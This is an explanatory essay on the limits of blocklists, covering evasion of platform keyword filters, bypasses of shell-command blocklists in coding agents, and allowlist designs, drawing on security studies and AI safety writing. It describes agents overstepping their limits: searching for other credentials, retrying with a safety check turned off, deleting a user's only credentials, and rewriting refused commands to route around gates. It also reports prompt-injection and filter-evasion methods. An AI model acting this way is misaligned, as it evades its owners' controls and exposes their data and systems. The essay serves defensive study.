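After press criticism in 2012, Instagram stopped returning search results for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users respelled the tags, for instance by doubling a letter. A typical tag acquired dozens of variants, which became more complex over time. Communities that used the variants had 15–30% higher participation and support, and their posts contained more references to self-harm.

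The paper's title is one of these respellings. The study shows convincingly that the restrictions failed to break up the communities. It doesn't establish that they made things worse, because the people who learned the new spellings were probably the most committed to begin with. We also can't tell from higher engagement among those who stayed how many others searched for a restricted tag, found nothing and gave up, and these were the people the policy was most likely to help.

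Instagram could have blocked close variants as well as exact matches. A six-letter tag with no doubled letters has 332 variants that differ by one letter: 6 with a letter missing, 150 with a letter replaced and 176 with a letter added. One rule can cover all of them. A rule that allows two changes covers tens of thousands of strings, and wider rules block more ordinary words. For short words, even one change is too many, since "bomb" is one letter away from "comb" and "tomb."

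*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who later avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether, which left the filter with nothing to match. Leaving out tags also makes their posts harder for sympathetic strangers to find.

TikTok users have developed a vocabulary of altered words, often called algospeak, such as "le$bean" for "lesbian." For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about it. The creators mostly used such spellings to protect videos they thought TikTok would remove unfairly, while making sure their audience could still find them. Nineteen interviews can't establish how often the spellings work, but they suggest that a platform shouldn't treat a coded spelling as a sign of harmful content, because people whose harmless posts get blocked also have a reason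 to disguise their words.

### Keyword filters on image and video models

A respelled hashtag works only if other people recognize it. Someone rewording a request to an AI model only needs the model to interpret the new wording as it did the old, and can test this privately as often as necessary.

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image model. They wrote or collected 6,432 prompts intended to produce pornography, violence, copyrighted characters and other prohibited images. Without a filter, an average of 79.0% of the prompts succeeded across 14 categories. A keyword list reduced this to 11.9%, compared with 17.0% for a trained classifier that read the prompts, and 51.0% and 66.2% for two filters that inspected the finished images.

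The keyword list worked best on subjects with their own vocabulary. For drug crimes, the success rate fell from 74.1% to 1.0%. For a miscellaneous category of disturbing images, which people can describe in ordinary words, it fell only from 78.9% to 29.4%.

These results are closer to a best case than to what a company should expect from prompts its staff haven't seen, because the team built the list for this benchmark after finding that existing lists covered too little. Every prompt was risky, so the test didn't measure how many harmless prompts the list would have refused.

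The team then replaced the listed words with invented strings that the model interprets in much the same way. This attack got many prohibited images past the keyword filter. The text classifier stopped this attack better than any other, because the altered prompts still resembled risky ones in meaning. But it was vulnerable to prompts that another language model had rewritten, for example as metaphors. Replacing a word list with a model that judges meaning therefore fixes one weakness but leaves others. Combining all four filters reduced the success rate of the original prompts to 8.9%, but some attacks still got through.

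Developers still use keyword lists as one layer among several. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a video-generation system that checks each prompt against a list of explicit words and rejects the prompt if any word matches. Before checking, the system reduces words to their dictionary forms, so that one entry covers the singular and the plural. A language model handles prompts whose meaning is less obvious.

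### What the lists block by mistake

A filter that rejects any text containing a listed word is more likely to reject long texts than short ones. Suppose that one word in 10,000 of harmless writing is on the list, and that these words are scattered at random. A 100-word message then has a 99% chance of passing, while a 5,000-word report has a 61% chance. An agent that applied this rule to the documents it reads would lose many of the longer ones.

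Google assembled C4, a collection of web pages for training language models, and removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene words. Dodge and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without this filter and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held about a fifth of the text.

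Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic. Only 31% were in groups that were mainly sexual, and the rest included pages about medicine, science and law. They also estimated the dialect of pages statistically and found that the filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The list didn't include any dialects, but the filter applied regardless of who was using a word or why, and some words that are offensive in one setting are ordinary in another.

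No user of C4 would have noticed a missing page. Wrong refusals stay hidden here, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder expected them to be noticed quickly. The same can happen when an agent skips a blocked document without saying so and writes its summary from the others.

Web filters in schools and libraries make errors of the same kind. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002), in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, imitated teenagers' searches and sorted the results by hand. They then tested seven filtering products, at different settings, on 2,467 health sites and 516 pornographic sites.

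| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Moving from the least to the most restrictive setting blocked about 20 more pornographic sites and more than 550 more health sites. Even at the least restrictive setting, where the average share of health sites blocked was low, the products blocked about 10% of those that came up in searches for terms such as "condoms" and "gay." The products are long out of date, but almost all the benefit came from the mildest setting, which is a reason to measure both harmful sites missed and useful sites blocked before tightening a filter.

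Lists of exact addresses cause fewer false positives, but when phishers keep changing addresses, operators may similarly be tempted to widen the entries, such as by blocking a server's numerical network address. More than half of the phishing sites in *7 Days Later* were behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for a very large number of websites. Unrelated sites often share a network address, so blocking one phishing site this way can block harmless sites too.

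### Entries that are costly to replace

Phishers and Instagram users both evaded the lists by changing the name while keeping everything that mattered to them. A list that matches exact names works much better when changing the name means losing something valuable.

Some phishing sites fit this description. In Oest and colleagues' data, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89.13% of the victims. The biggest campaign lasted 259 days and drew 145,306 recorded visits from the company's customers, with only 41 reported addresses. The phishers ran it on a legitimate website they had broken into. A break-in is harder to repeat than a respelling, and a listing on the first day could have protected people for months. Signatures worked best against widespread malware for the same reason.

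Blocklist entries are more useful when they are hard for an attacker to replace. A fraudster who sends a fake invoice to a firm's AI agent can rephrase it in seconds and register a new domain in minutes, but opening another bank account under a false name to receive the money means getting past a bank's identity checks. A list of account numbers from earlier frauds should therefore stay useful for longer than a list of suspicious phrases or sender domains. It would also block few genuine bills, since an account number normally belongs to one customer, while the same words can appear in both genuine and fake invoices. The list can't stop the first payment to a new fraudulent account, so the firm would still need a rule that compares each payee with the details on file.

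## Blocklists of shell commands in coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex search files, run tests and install software by writing commands for a shell to run, and many owners keep a blocklist of commands that should be refused. Getting past such a blocklist seldom requires obtaining anything new, because the operating system already includes alternative commands, whereas a phisher whose address is blocked has to obtain another one.

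### Why a shell is hard to cover with a list

Many different shell commands can have the same effect. In a standard installation of Debian, a version of Linux, Chen and Lin counted more than 200 commands that can display a file's contents. Some are designed for that purpose, and others can do it while performing another task.

General-purpose tools can also start other programs. A programming language's interpreter exists to do this, and a command that runs a project's tests starts whatever the project's files specify. A gate that checks the name of the first program cannot detect the others. Even experienced developers miss some of these tools. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of interpreters, shells and similar programs that a model must review, even when the user has written a rule allowing them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard utility that can start a shell,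 and they reported the gap to Anthropic.

The shell also changes the command after the gate has checked it, replacing variables with their values and wildcards with the names of all matching files before running it. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that in all of them, the gate parses the command with its own parser and, if it permits the command, passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Any difference between the two readings is a possible bypass, even when the gate, the shell and the program each work as designed.

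### What counts as a fragile list

Chen and Lin's running example is a blocklist from a real project. Its six rules block six common commands for displaying text whenever the file's name contains ".env", an ending that developers often give to files with passwords and other secrets. The rules are clearly meant to keep the agent from reading these files, but other commands on the same machine can also display them.

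In symbols, a rule is a yes-or-no test *r*(*c*, *a*) on a command *c* and its arguments *a*, and a command performs an operation *o* if it takes the machine from state *s* to state *s*′ = *o*(*s*). (Displaying a file counts as a change of state, because the text ends up in the output.)

Let *W* be the set of command lines that perform *o* on a given machine, and let *B* be the set of command lines that the list blocks.

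- The list targets *o* if it refuses at least one way of performing it: *W* ∩ *B* ≠ ∅.
- It blocks *o* fully if it refuses every way: *W* ⊆ *B*.
- It is fragile if it targets *o* but also permits some way of performing it: *W* ∩ *B* ≠ ∅ and *W* ∖ *B* ≠ ∅.

The bypass share for an operation is the number of fragile lists divided by the number of lists that target it.

Chen and Lin infer what each owner meant to prevent from the commands the list blocks, because they didn't ask the owners. This is reasonable for the ".env" list, and an owner who wanted to prevent deletion would block at least one deletion command. It works less well for programs with many uses. An owner may block a language interpreter only to stop the agent from running scripts, but Chen and Lin count that list as targeting every file operation the interpreter can perform. The list then counts as fragile for failing to prevent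 something its owner may never have meant to prevent, which raises the bypass shares by an unknown amount.

### How the test worked

Chen and Lin restricted the test to seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. Their program, ShellSieve, works through the commands on the machine as follows:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives a command's documentation and proposes arguments that might make the command perform one of the operations on its own, without help from another command.
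2. ShellSieve runs the proposal in a sandbox with planted files and checks the effect. For reading, the planted file contains a random string, which must appear in the output. For a change of permissions, the file starts out with different ones, so a command that does nothing can't pass.
3. If the check fails, the model sees the error and revises its proposal, for up to five rounds.
4. ShellSieve does the same for the commands that a blocklist names, to find out which operations the list targets. It then looks for other commands that perform those operations and that the list permits.

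The evaluation leaves out bypasses that combine commands, which its rules forbid, and others that the model did not propose, so the results are minimums under the paper's definition of a fragile list. The whole evaluation took three hours and $25 of model use, which an attacker targeting one list could easily afford.

### What produces the range

The 1,709 lists contain 13,332 rules, or about eight each. The headline range of 69.0–98.6% combines seven bypass shares, one for each operation.

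Some operations can be performed by far more commands than others, which probably explains much of the range. The table shows how many commands the owners of fragile lists would have to add to block each operation fully.

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
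| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change ownership | 7 | 11 | 12 |

An owner who wants to prevent permission changes has only a short list of commands to block. For file reading, nobody seems to have come close to blocking it by naming commands. At least 1.4% of the lists that target file reading block it fully, since no operation's bypass share exceeds 98.6%, but every other list omits at least 200 commands that can read files. If owners had built the complete lists one command at a time, some other lists should be nearly complete. The complete lists therefore probably contain one very broad rule, such as a refusal of every shell command.

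To fully block every operation that a list targets, its owner would have to add 180 commands on average and 603 at most. For a typical list of eight rules, that means adding more than twenty times as many entries as it already has, and the list would be complete only until someone installed new software. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because another analysis in the same paper covers only 144 commands in total, fewer than the 217 for reading alone. ShellSieve may have counted several forms of one command separately.

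The problem occurs across projects of varying popularity and across agents. Chen and Lin grouped the projects by GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and the bypass share was above 44.4% in every group for every operation. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest share for four of the seven operations, but only 11 lists came from such projects, so one or two lists could change the order. The share was also above 46.2% for each of the three agents. The sample has 1,000 lists for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode (an open-source agent), and 136 for Codex, where the blocklist feature was still experimental.

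### Why owners leave commands out

Chen and Lin conclude that many owners don't know the less common commands. They ranked commands by popularity, using a Debian survey of installed software, and found that rarer commands were more likely to be bypasses. The pattern was strong for reading, writing and creating files, but almost absent for deletion, which more lists target than any other operation. Their explanation fits these results well, but the results would look the same if owners knew a rare command and didn't expect the agent to use it.

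They also conclude that owners deliberately leave some versatile commands off their blocklists because the agent needs them for ordinary work. Commands that perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. A command that can both copy and delete could get past lists that target either operation, so it would get past more lists even if every omission were an oversight.

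They reject the idea that owners overlook commands whose documentation obscures what the commands can do. When a command's short community-written summary mentioned an operation, the command was a bypass for it 40.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% when the summary didn't. But there are probably far more commands whose summary doesn't mention the operation, so they could still account for most of the bypasses.

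If a blocklist lacks a command because whoever wrote it didn't know about that command, a tool like ShellSieve can supply the missing entry. It can't help with a command that the agent needs, because the command's name alone isn't enough to tell good uses from bad ones, as with paying invoices.

### From a gap to a harmful command

A gap in a blocklist causes harm only if an agent runs a command that gets through it. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who can dictate the agent's exact command, which is the hardest case for a blocklist, and don't estimate how often this is possible. Li tested it on a small scale by hiding instructions in a project's introductory file. The open-source agents OpenCode and Roo Code carried out the forbidden action in all nine trials with the model gpt-5.6-luna, and in three of nine with deepseek-v4.1-flash. The choice of model can evidently make a large difference,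 but an owner can't rely on the model to prevent such attacks.

If a command matches no rule, the user may still reject it when asked for approval. But Chen and Lin consider the blocklist the most important safeguard, because users approve nearly every request.

All seven operations concern files on a single machine. Chen and Lin left out network connections because testing them would have required simulated servers, so the study has no figures for sending a file to an outsider. An attacker who wants a company's passwords has to send them out as well as read them. A blocklist for network commands could be more or less complete than one for files.

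### What became of vendors' lists

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, retired its blocklist in 2025 after *The Denylist Delusion* (Backslash Security, 2025) reported four ways to bypass it. Anthropic replaced Claude Code's blocklists of dangerous arguments with an allowlist after RyotaK, a security engineer, found eight ways to bypass them. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes these bypasses, which share the identifier CVE-2025-66032. *GuardFall* (Adversa AI, June 2026) surveyed eleven open-source agents and found that ten failed to stop dangerous commands. Five of the ten had a text-matching guard that testers bypassed, and the other five had no guard or relied on a sandbox that users can switch off.

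Cursor first told Backslash Security that users could write more complete blocklists. Chen and Lin's repair figures suggest how much work that would take, and it couldn't have succeeded with Cursor's way of matching commands. As Backslash Security showed, any listed command could be rewritten in unlimited ways that the list didn't match.

Li counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass the approval of shell commands in agents. One open-source agent, OpenClaw, accounts for 113 of them.

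### Parsing commands as the shell does

If a gate parsed each command exactly as the shell does, different spellings of the same command would no longer matter. Claude Code does some of this parsing. According to Anthropic, it splits a line into its separate commands and applies a deny rule if any of them matches, even one nested inside another. It runs the line without asking only if every command is allowed.

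Continue, the one agent that passed Adversa AI's survey, breaks a command into the pieces that the shell would use, checks nested commands by the same rules, and asks the user about anything that depends on the value of a variable. None of 21 disguised commands ran without Continue asking the user first. But many ordinary commands also contain variables, so a developer has to confirm several harmless commands in each session. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips these questions, and in that mode 18 of 24 harmful commands ran or would have run.

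Imitating a shell's parser is also difficult. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI, two of the agents that Li tested, use the same parsing library, and a defect in it caused both agents' deny rules to miss an entire command. Li reported the defect to the developers in November 2026.

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines parsing with a judgment about danger. Its gate rewrites each command into a standard form, scores it on its structure, the program it runs, the files it touches and its resemblance to known dangerous patterns, and sends doubtful cases to a language model. The gate wrongly refused only 0.91% of harmless commands. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful commands caught with the share of refusals that were correct, was 85.64%, compared with 72.62% for the best set of fixed rules. The test set was balanced between harmful and harmless commands, so these figures imply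 that the gate caught about 76% of the harmful ones. An adaptive adversary needs only one harmful command that the gate misses, and Liu and colleagues present the gate as a tool to use alongside sandboxing.

Even when a gate splits a command line into commands exactly as the shell does, a program can do harm through its own arguments, by writing a file or starting another program. Li tested this with 55 command lines built only from programs on a read-only allowlist, such as tools for displaying and searching text. The eight agents' gates permitted between 9 and 47 of them. Mistral Vibe's gate permitted 20, even though its developers had written special checks for 15 programs. Continue's gate permitted the fewest, 9, so its design is better than the others but not quite the sound defense that Adversa AI describes. An early version of Li's own gate, which had no rules about programs' arguments,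 permitted 32.

The finished gate, ShellPlan, parses each command once and starts the programs itself, so no shell interprets the text again. It has a list of acceptable arguments for each common program it covers, and it sends everything else to a person for review. In tests, it permitted none of 4,174 harmful commands and sent 7.5% of 161 harmless read-only commands to a person, compared with 23% for Codex.

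Li also measured how ShellPlan affects agents' work when nobody is there to approve the commands it refers. With six leading models, agents finished 56 of 60 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and all 60 without a gate. With four smaller models, they finished 18 of 40 with ShellPlan and 33 without a gate. Some of the tasks deliberately called for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. In recordings of agents' earlier work, ShellPlan permitted 75% of the read-only steps in one collection and none in another, where every command began by changing the current folder, which ShellPlan can't yet handle. Li designed the tests that produced the perfect security score, and earlier audits found 14 security flaws in ShellPlan, so an outsider may well find more.

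Better parsing helps, but ShellPlan gets its best results by switching from a blocklist to an allowlist. It lists the arguments it accepts and refuses anything else by default.

The policy matters even when the parser stays the same. Li ran the same 968 harmful commands through each agent's gate under a read-only allowlist, then under broader permissions with a blocklist.

| Agent | Permitted under the read-only allowlist | Permitted under broad permissions with a blocklist |
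|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Codex | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 36.4% |
| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 87.0% |
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 70.4% |

The other two agents, Cline and Continue, gave the same result under both policies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to blocklists, because "harmful" here means anything a read-only policy forbids, and the blocklist wasn't written to forbid all of it. Still, every gate in the table permitted more with the blocklist. The differences between agents are just as striking. Roo Code permitted far more with an allowlist than Codex did with a blocklist.

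### A backstop for accidents

A more modest defense of blocklists is that they stop accidents, because an agent tends to write a given command the same way each time.

Chen and Lin's bypass share is the wrong measure for judging a blocklist as a backstop against accidents. If an agent makes 100 mistaken deletions in a year, 95 of them with the most common deletion command, a blocklist with only that command stops 95 accidents, even though it is fragile by their definition and lacks dozens of other commands. To judge a backstop, we would need to know how often agents use each form of a command, and a collection of blocklists doesn't contain that information.

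Agents vary their commands even when no attacker is involved. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes blocking a program because the agent kept starting a server with it. The agent then wrote the command slightly differently, and the program ran. This is one anecdote about a feature that Cursor has since removed, and Claude Code's deny rules now cover that variation. But the list failed to prevent even a nuisance, although the user had blocked the right program.

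A backstop blocklist is easiest to justify when it is short and covers only disastrous commands. Continue has a fixed list like this, which blocks commands such as those that erase the system's main folders, and its automatic mode can't override it. In Adversa AI's test of that mode, six harmful commands didn't run, and the fixed list stopped all six. The list should also cause few false positives, since people rarely need an agent to erase a system folder.

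The danger is that people will rely on such a list for more than this. Backslash Security argues that a weak protection can be worse than none, because users relax and don't look for a better one. Adversa AI similarly argues that teams switch off human review because they trust text filters. Neither company measured the effect, and both sell security services. Clear labels would reduce the risk. Cursor still has an allowlist, but describes it to users on its *agent security* page as a best-effort feature and not a security control.

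How well a backstop works also depends on what the agent does after a refusal. In Li's tests, ShellPlan refused at least one command in 54 runs of harmless tasks, and in 38 of them the agent rewrote its command and tried again. In 27 runs, the agent completed the task this way, using commands that ShellPlan accepts. With a blocklist, an agent that keeps rewriting refused commands could end up running a harmful one that nobody had listed.

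## When the agent itself looks for an unlisted route

In Li's tests, agents rewrote commands that ShellPlan had refused, looking for another way to finish a harmless task. Even with no attacker involved, this kind of search can find the gaps in a blocklist much as an adaptive adversary does.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described this problem in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If an AI finds that *X* is the best way to reach its goal and its programmers forbid *X*, the next-best option may be something very similar that the ban doesn't cover.

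His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that isn't on the list. When the programmers forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin. After one more ban, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well until it becomes capable enough to think of altering people's brains directly.

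The argument has three premises:

1. The agent keeps its goal after a ban and goes on looking for ways to reach it.
2. It has so many options that nobody can check them all.
3. The ban describes a route, not the reason for forbidding it.

If all three hold, the best remaining route is likely to resemble the forbidden one, because similar routes tend to work for similar reasons. That route is then likely to do similar harm.

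Suppose the office agent has to get a client its sales figures by noon. The spreadsheet also contains other customers' names and prices, which shouldn't leave the firm. The agent ranks its options by how likely each is to meet the deadline.

| Route | Chance of success | Exposes other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the spreadsheet | 98% | Yes |
| Paste the whole table into a message | 96% | Yes |
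| Share the spreadsheet by link | 93% | Yes |
| Write a summary of this client's figures | 85% | No |
| Ask the manager what to send | 60% | No |

If the manager bans attachments, the agent pastes the table, and its chance of success falls by only two points. If the manager bans that too, the agent shares a link. It writes the summary only after the manager adds a third ban, on links. In general, an owner who bans harmful routes one at a time needs a ban for every harmful route that scores higher than the best harmless one. If the mail provider later adds a shared workspace with a 90% chance of success, the agent exposes the customers again.

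Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose from a set of approved strategies rather than from all strategies except the banned ones. An allowlist with only the last two routes would have kept the agent out of the new workspace. But the agent also searches an allowlist for the option it ranks highest. If someone has approved sharing by link, as the colleague did in the first example, the agent will choose it over the summary every time. A wrong entry is therefore more dangerous with an agent that ranks its options than with one that would rarely use that entry.

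### Does the goal survive the ban?

The programmers in Yudkowsky's example try to change the AI's goal by subtracting points for each forbidden outcome. A gate only removes a route and leaves the agent's goal unchanged, so the first premise fits gates at least as well as it fits his example.

An agent could treat a refusal as evidence about what its user wants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a hypothetical babysitting robot that tries to do what the mother wants without knowing in advance what that is. When she blocks the door and screams at it not to take the children to the park, it concludes that she probably doesn't want them to go, so it has no reason to look for another way out.

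How much an agent learns this way depends on what else could explain the refusal. Suppose the office agent starts out 90% sure that the manager doesn't mind the client seeing the other customers' prices. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the firm would block attachments if the manager did mind, and a 20% chance if not, perhaps as a precaution against viruses. After the refusal, the probability that the manager minds rises from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, so the agent still thinks that pasting the table is probably fine. If the refusal had included the reason, the agent would have known whether the manager minded.

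Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky on Arbital that maximizing a goal while ruling out bad solutions one by one "looks totally doomed." He took this as a reason not to build AI systems that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal, and he doubted that reasonable people would try to patch such a design. He was right to the extent that nobody gives today's coding agents a formula for happiness to maximize. But Yudkowsky's argument also applies to any search that continues after one route is closed, and Li's agents searched this way.

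### When nothing similar is left

The argument fails when the agent has few options. In Yudkowsky's example of tic-tac-toe, an agent forbidden to play in the center can't find another square that works in almost the same way, because anyone can check all nine squares.

Similarly, Chen and Lin found that few shell commands can change a file's permissions, while far more can read a file. A firm can also reduce the number of options. If the office agent has no shell and only one payment tool, blocking that tool leaves it no similar way to pay. It could still ask a colleague to make the payment, much as the AI in Yudkowsky's story plans to pay humans, so the firm has to count the people it can write to among the agent's options.

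### Learning the reason from the bans

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, is forbidden to break white vases, and then breaks a blue one. He suggests that the owner could have the robot work out what the bans have in common instead of adding one for every color. Even the ban on white vases requires some generalization, since it has to apply in every room and every kind of light. Armstrong then asks whether an AI could generalize much further, and infer from bans on breaking vases, vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings that it shouldn't imprison small children.

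One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for every other color. Another replied that this works only if the rule we want is the simplest one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the examples may be "get the button pressed" rather than what they intended. This seems to me to be a limit of the method. Armstrong later wrote that he didn't really agree with his post any more.

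Yudkowsky doubts that a few examples can convey the reason for a ban. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is very complicated, and so is the set of things people would object to. This argument is weaker for language models, which have learned what such words mean in ordinary use and can apply "other customers' prices are confidential" to a pasted table as easily as to an attachment. Testing is still needed to find out whether they follow such a rule when breaking it would help them complete a task.

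### Agents that were trying to help

Anthropic's incident log contains two kinds of overeager action. In the first, something blocked the agent's route and it took a similar one. One agent searched for other credentials after a login error. Another, whose deployment failed a safety check, tried again with the check turned off. These cases fit Yudkowsky's pattern well.

In other cases, nothing was blocking the agent. When a user said "cancel my job," one agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have belonged to somebody else. Another tried to post a script on an outside sharing site to get help with debugging. Others uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a live database. These incidents happened inside a leading AI company, but because they were selected for the log, they can't be used to estimate how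 often such behavior occurs.

Honest mistakes need a different remedy. An agent that understands the rule against damaging shared data may still delete a shared database if it believes the database is a test copy. Explaining the reason for a ban helps with an agent that oversteps, but this agent needs correct information or a gate that checks who owns the database.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured overstepping on harmless tasks with no gate in place. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted the credentials. A blocklist of action names couldn't have prevented this without also preventing the cleanup, because both are file deletions.

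The team also ran 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had consented to. With the model Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the statement was included and 15.8% when it was removed. With GLM-4.6, the rates were 0.0% and 17.1%. In the full benchmark of 500 tasks, which also varied the prompts in several other ways, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 76 tasks were hand-picked, so stating the limits probably helps less in everyday use than their results suggest.

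The agent's design mattered more than the model. With the same Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 27.7% of runs and OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask, in 1.1%. But *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from an overlapping team, casts doubt on whether OpenHands is the safer design. It found overstepping in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, and OpenHands with GLM-5 had the highest rate of any combination, at 57.20%. The benchmark deliberately favored the kinds of task that had already caused trouble, added small nudges toward overstepping, and also counted files the agent added or deleted without being asked. Its rates therefore don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, and the two studies together don't settle which agent is safest.

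Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code tries to stop the agent from looking for a way around a block. When its classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and the user takes over. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions.

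The limit on refusals is less useful against gaps, because an unlisted route produces no refusal to count. If a gate blocks only attachments, the office agent is refused once, pastes the table and finishes. If the gate blocks all three harmful routes, the agent reaches the limit just before it would have tried the summary, and the manager has to step in. Involving the manager is reasonable to keep the prices confidential, but the limit triggers this only where the gate was already working.

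### A learned list of permitted changes

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed listing permitted effects instead of forbidden routes. Writing as TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), he considered a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Since nobody can list everything the robot shouldn't do, his method allows a few kinds of change and penalizes all others:

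1. The agent keeps a set of probabilities for what each object is.
2. It learns the permitted changes from demonstrations, such as a video of somebody slicing a carrot.
3. After each action, it compares its new probabilities with the old ones.
4. If probability has moved from one kind of object to another in a way that isn't on the list, the agent pays a penalty in proportion to the amount moved.

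If the agent was 80% sure that an object was a vase and is now only 10% sure because it sees fragments, it receives a penalty for the 0.7 drop in probability. The list treats a change and its reverse separately, so it can allow mending a vase without a penalty while still penalizing breaking one.

A second version drops the named kinds and represents each object as a point in a space where similar objects are close together. The penalty for a change from *z*₁ to *z*₂ depends on its distance from the nearest permitted change. That distance is the minimum of *d*(*z*₁, *s*) + *d*(*z*₂, *e*) over the whole list of permitted changes, where *s* is the start of a permitted change and *e* is its end.

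Turner tested the first version in 100 small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The agent with the list broke none and completed every world at reasonable amounts of sensor noise, but it failed up to 10 worlds when the noise was highest. This shows that the mechanism works where there are few kinds of object and every harm is a visible change from one kind to another.

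The method penalizes unlisted changes but doesn't block them, so an agent will still break the vase if the reward is high enough. Turner has since added a warning to the post that it is a misconception to treat rewards as specifying an agent's goals. Rewards shape what an agent learns to do in training, but it may not keep avoiding penalized changes afterward.

Rohin Shah, in *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (2018), liked the proposal because, like other allowlists, it is safe by default, but he worried about how the list would generalize. Allowing the agent to repaint a tile from any of ten colors to any other takes 90 entries, and the demonstrations won't include them all. But if the agent infers from red-to-blue that blue-to-red is also fine, it might make the same inference about traffic lights. An allowlist that generalizes can permit things nobody approved, which makes it less safe by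 default.

Abram Demski, commenting on Turner's post, thought the worst problem was "clinginess," which Turner had named himself. The agent is penalized for every unlisted change it observes, including those other people make, so it has a reason to stop them from changing anything. Demski argued that a safeguard shouldn't make a well-behaved AI misbehave, and that this one could. He also pointed out that if the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent can leave vases to fall after it has finished. If the penalty covers later effects too, the agent might cure a patient and then kill him, because a living patient goes on to cause many unlisted changes.

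In a follow-up, Turner proposed penalizing the agent only for effects that wouldn't have occurred if it had done nothing, while making allowance for how people respond to its actions. This removes the agent's reason to restrain other people, but it also means the agent isn't penalized for harm it gets a person to do, for instance by threats. Yudkowsky's AI does something close to this when it pays humans to administer heroin. Turner became more pessimistic about finding a short solution that avoids judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

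For an agent that works with files and messages, a more immediate problem on Turner's list is that his method doesn't account for information. It wouldn't penalize the agent for passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, because the drive is still a drive. Nor would it penalize sending the salary table to the whole staff, since the table itself doesn't change.

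## Application control, web script policies and the argument for listing what is permitted

Turner tested his list of permitted changes in small grid worlds. Security teams have used simpler allowlists on a far larger scale for more than a decade to decide which programs a computer may start and which scripts a web page may run. Both kinds of allowlist face real attackers and must still let people do their work.

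The argument for an allowlist has four premises:

1. The items people need are few and change slowly, and the list's author knows what they are.
2. The gate can tell whether an item is really the one on the list.
3. A listed item does no harm, however anybody uses it.
4. The list stays about as short as the work requires.

If all four conditions hold, a gate that refuses everything not on the list will stop almost all the harm and very little of the work. Ranum's comparison of 30 applications with 75,000 viruses supports only the claim that the needed items are few. The 40 office actions met the condition about harmless use only by the assumption that none of them was both harmful and needed.

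### Recognizing an approved program

With application control, the operating system refuses to start any program that the organization hasn't approved. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards agency NIST, compares several ways to recognize an approved program. Organizations mostly rely on three of them.

| Rule | What it admits | When somebody has to edit the list |
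|---|---|---|
| Hash | One exact file | At every update |
| Publisher | Anything a given company has signed | When the firm adopts a new supplier, or a supplier changes its signing key |
| Path | Anything in a given folder | Rarely |

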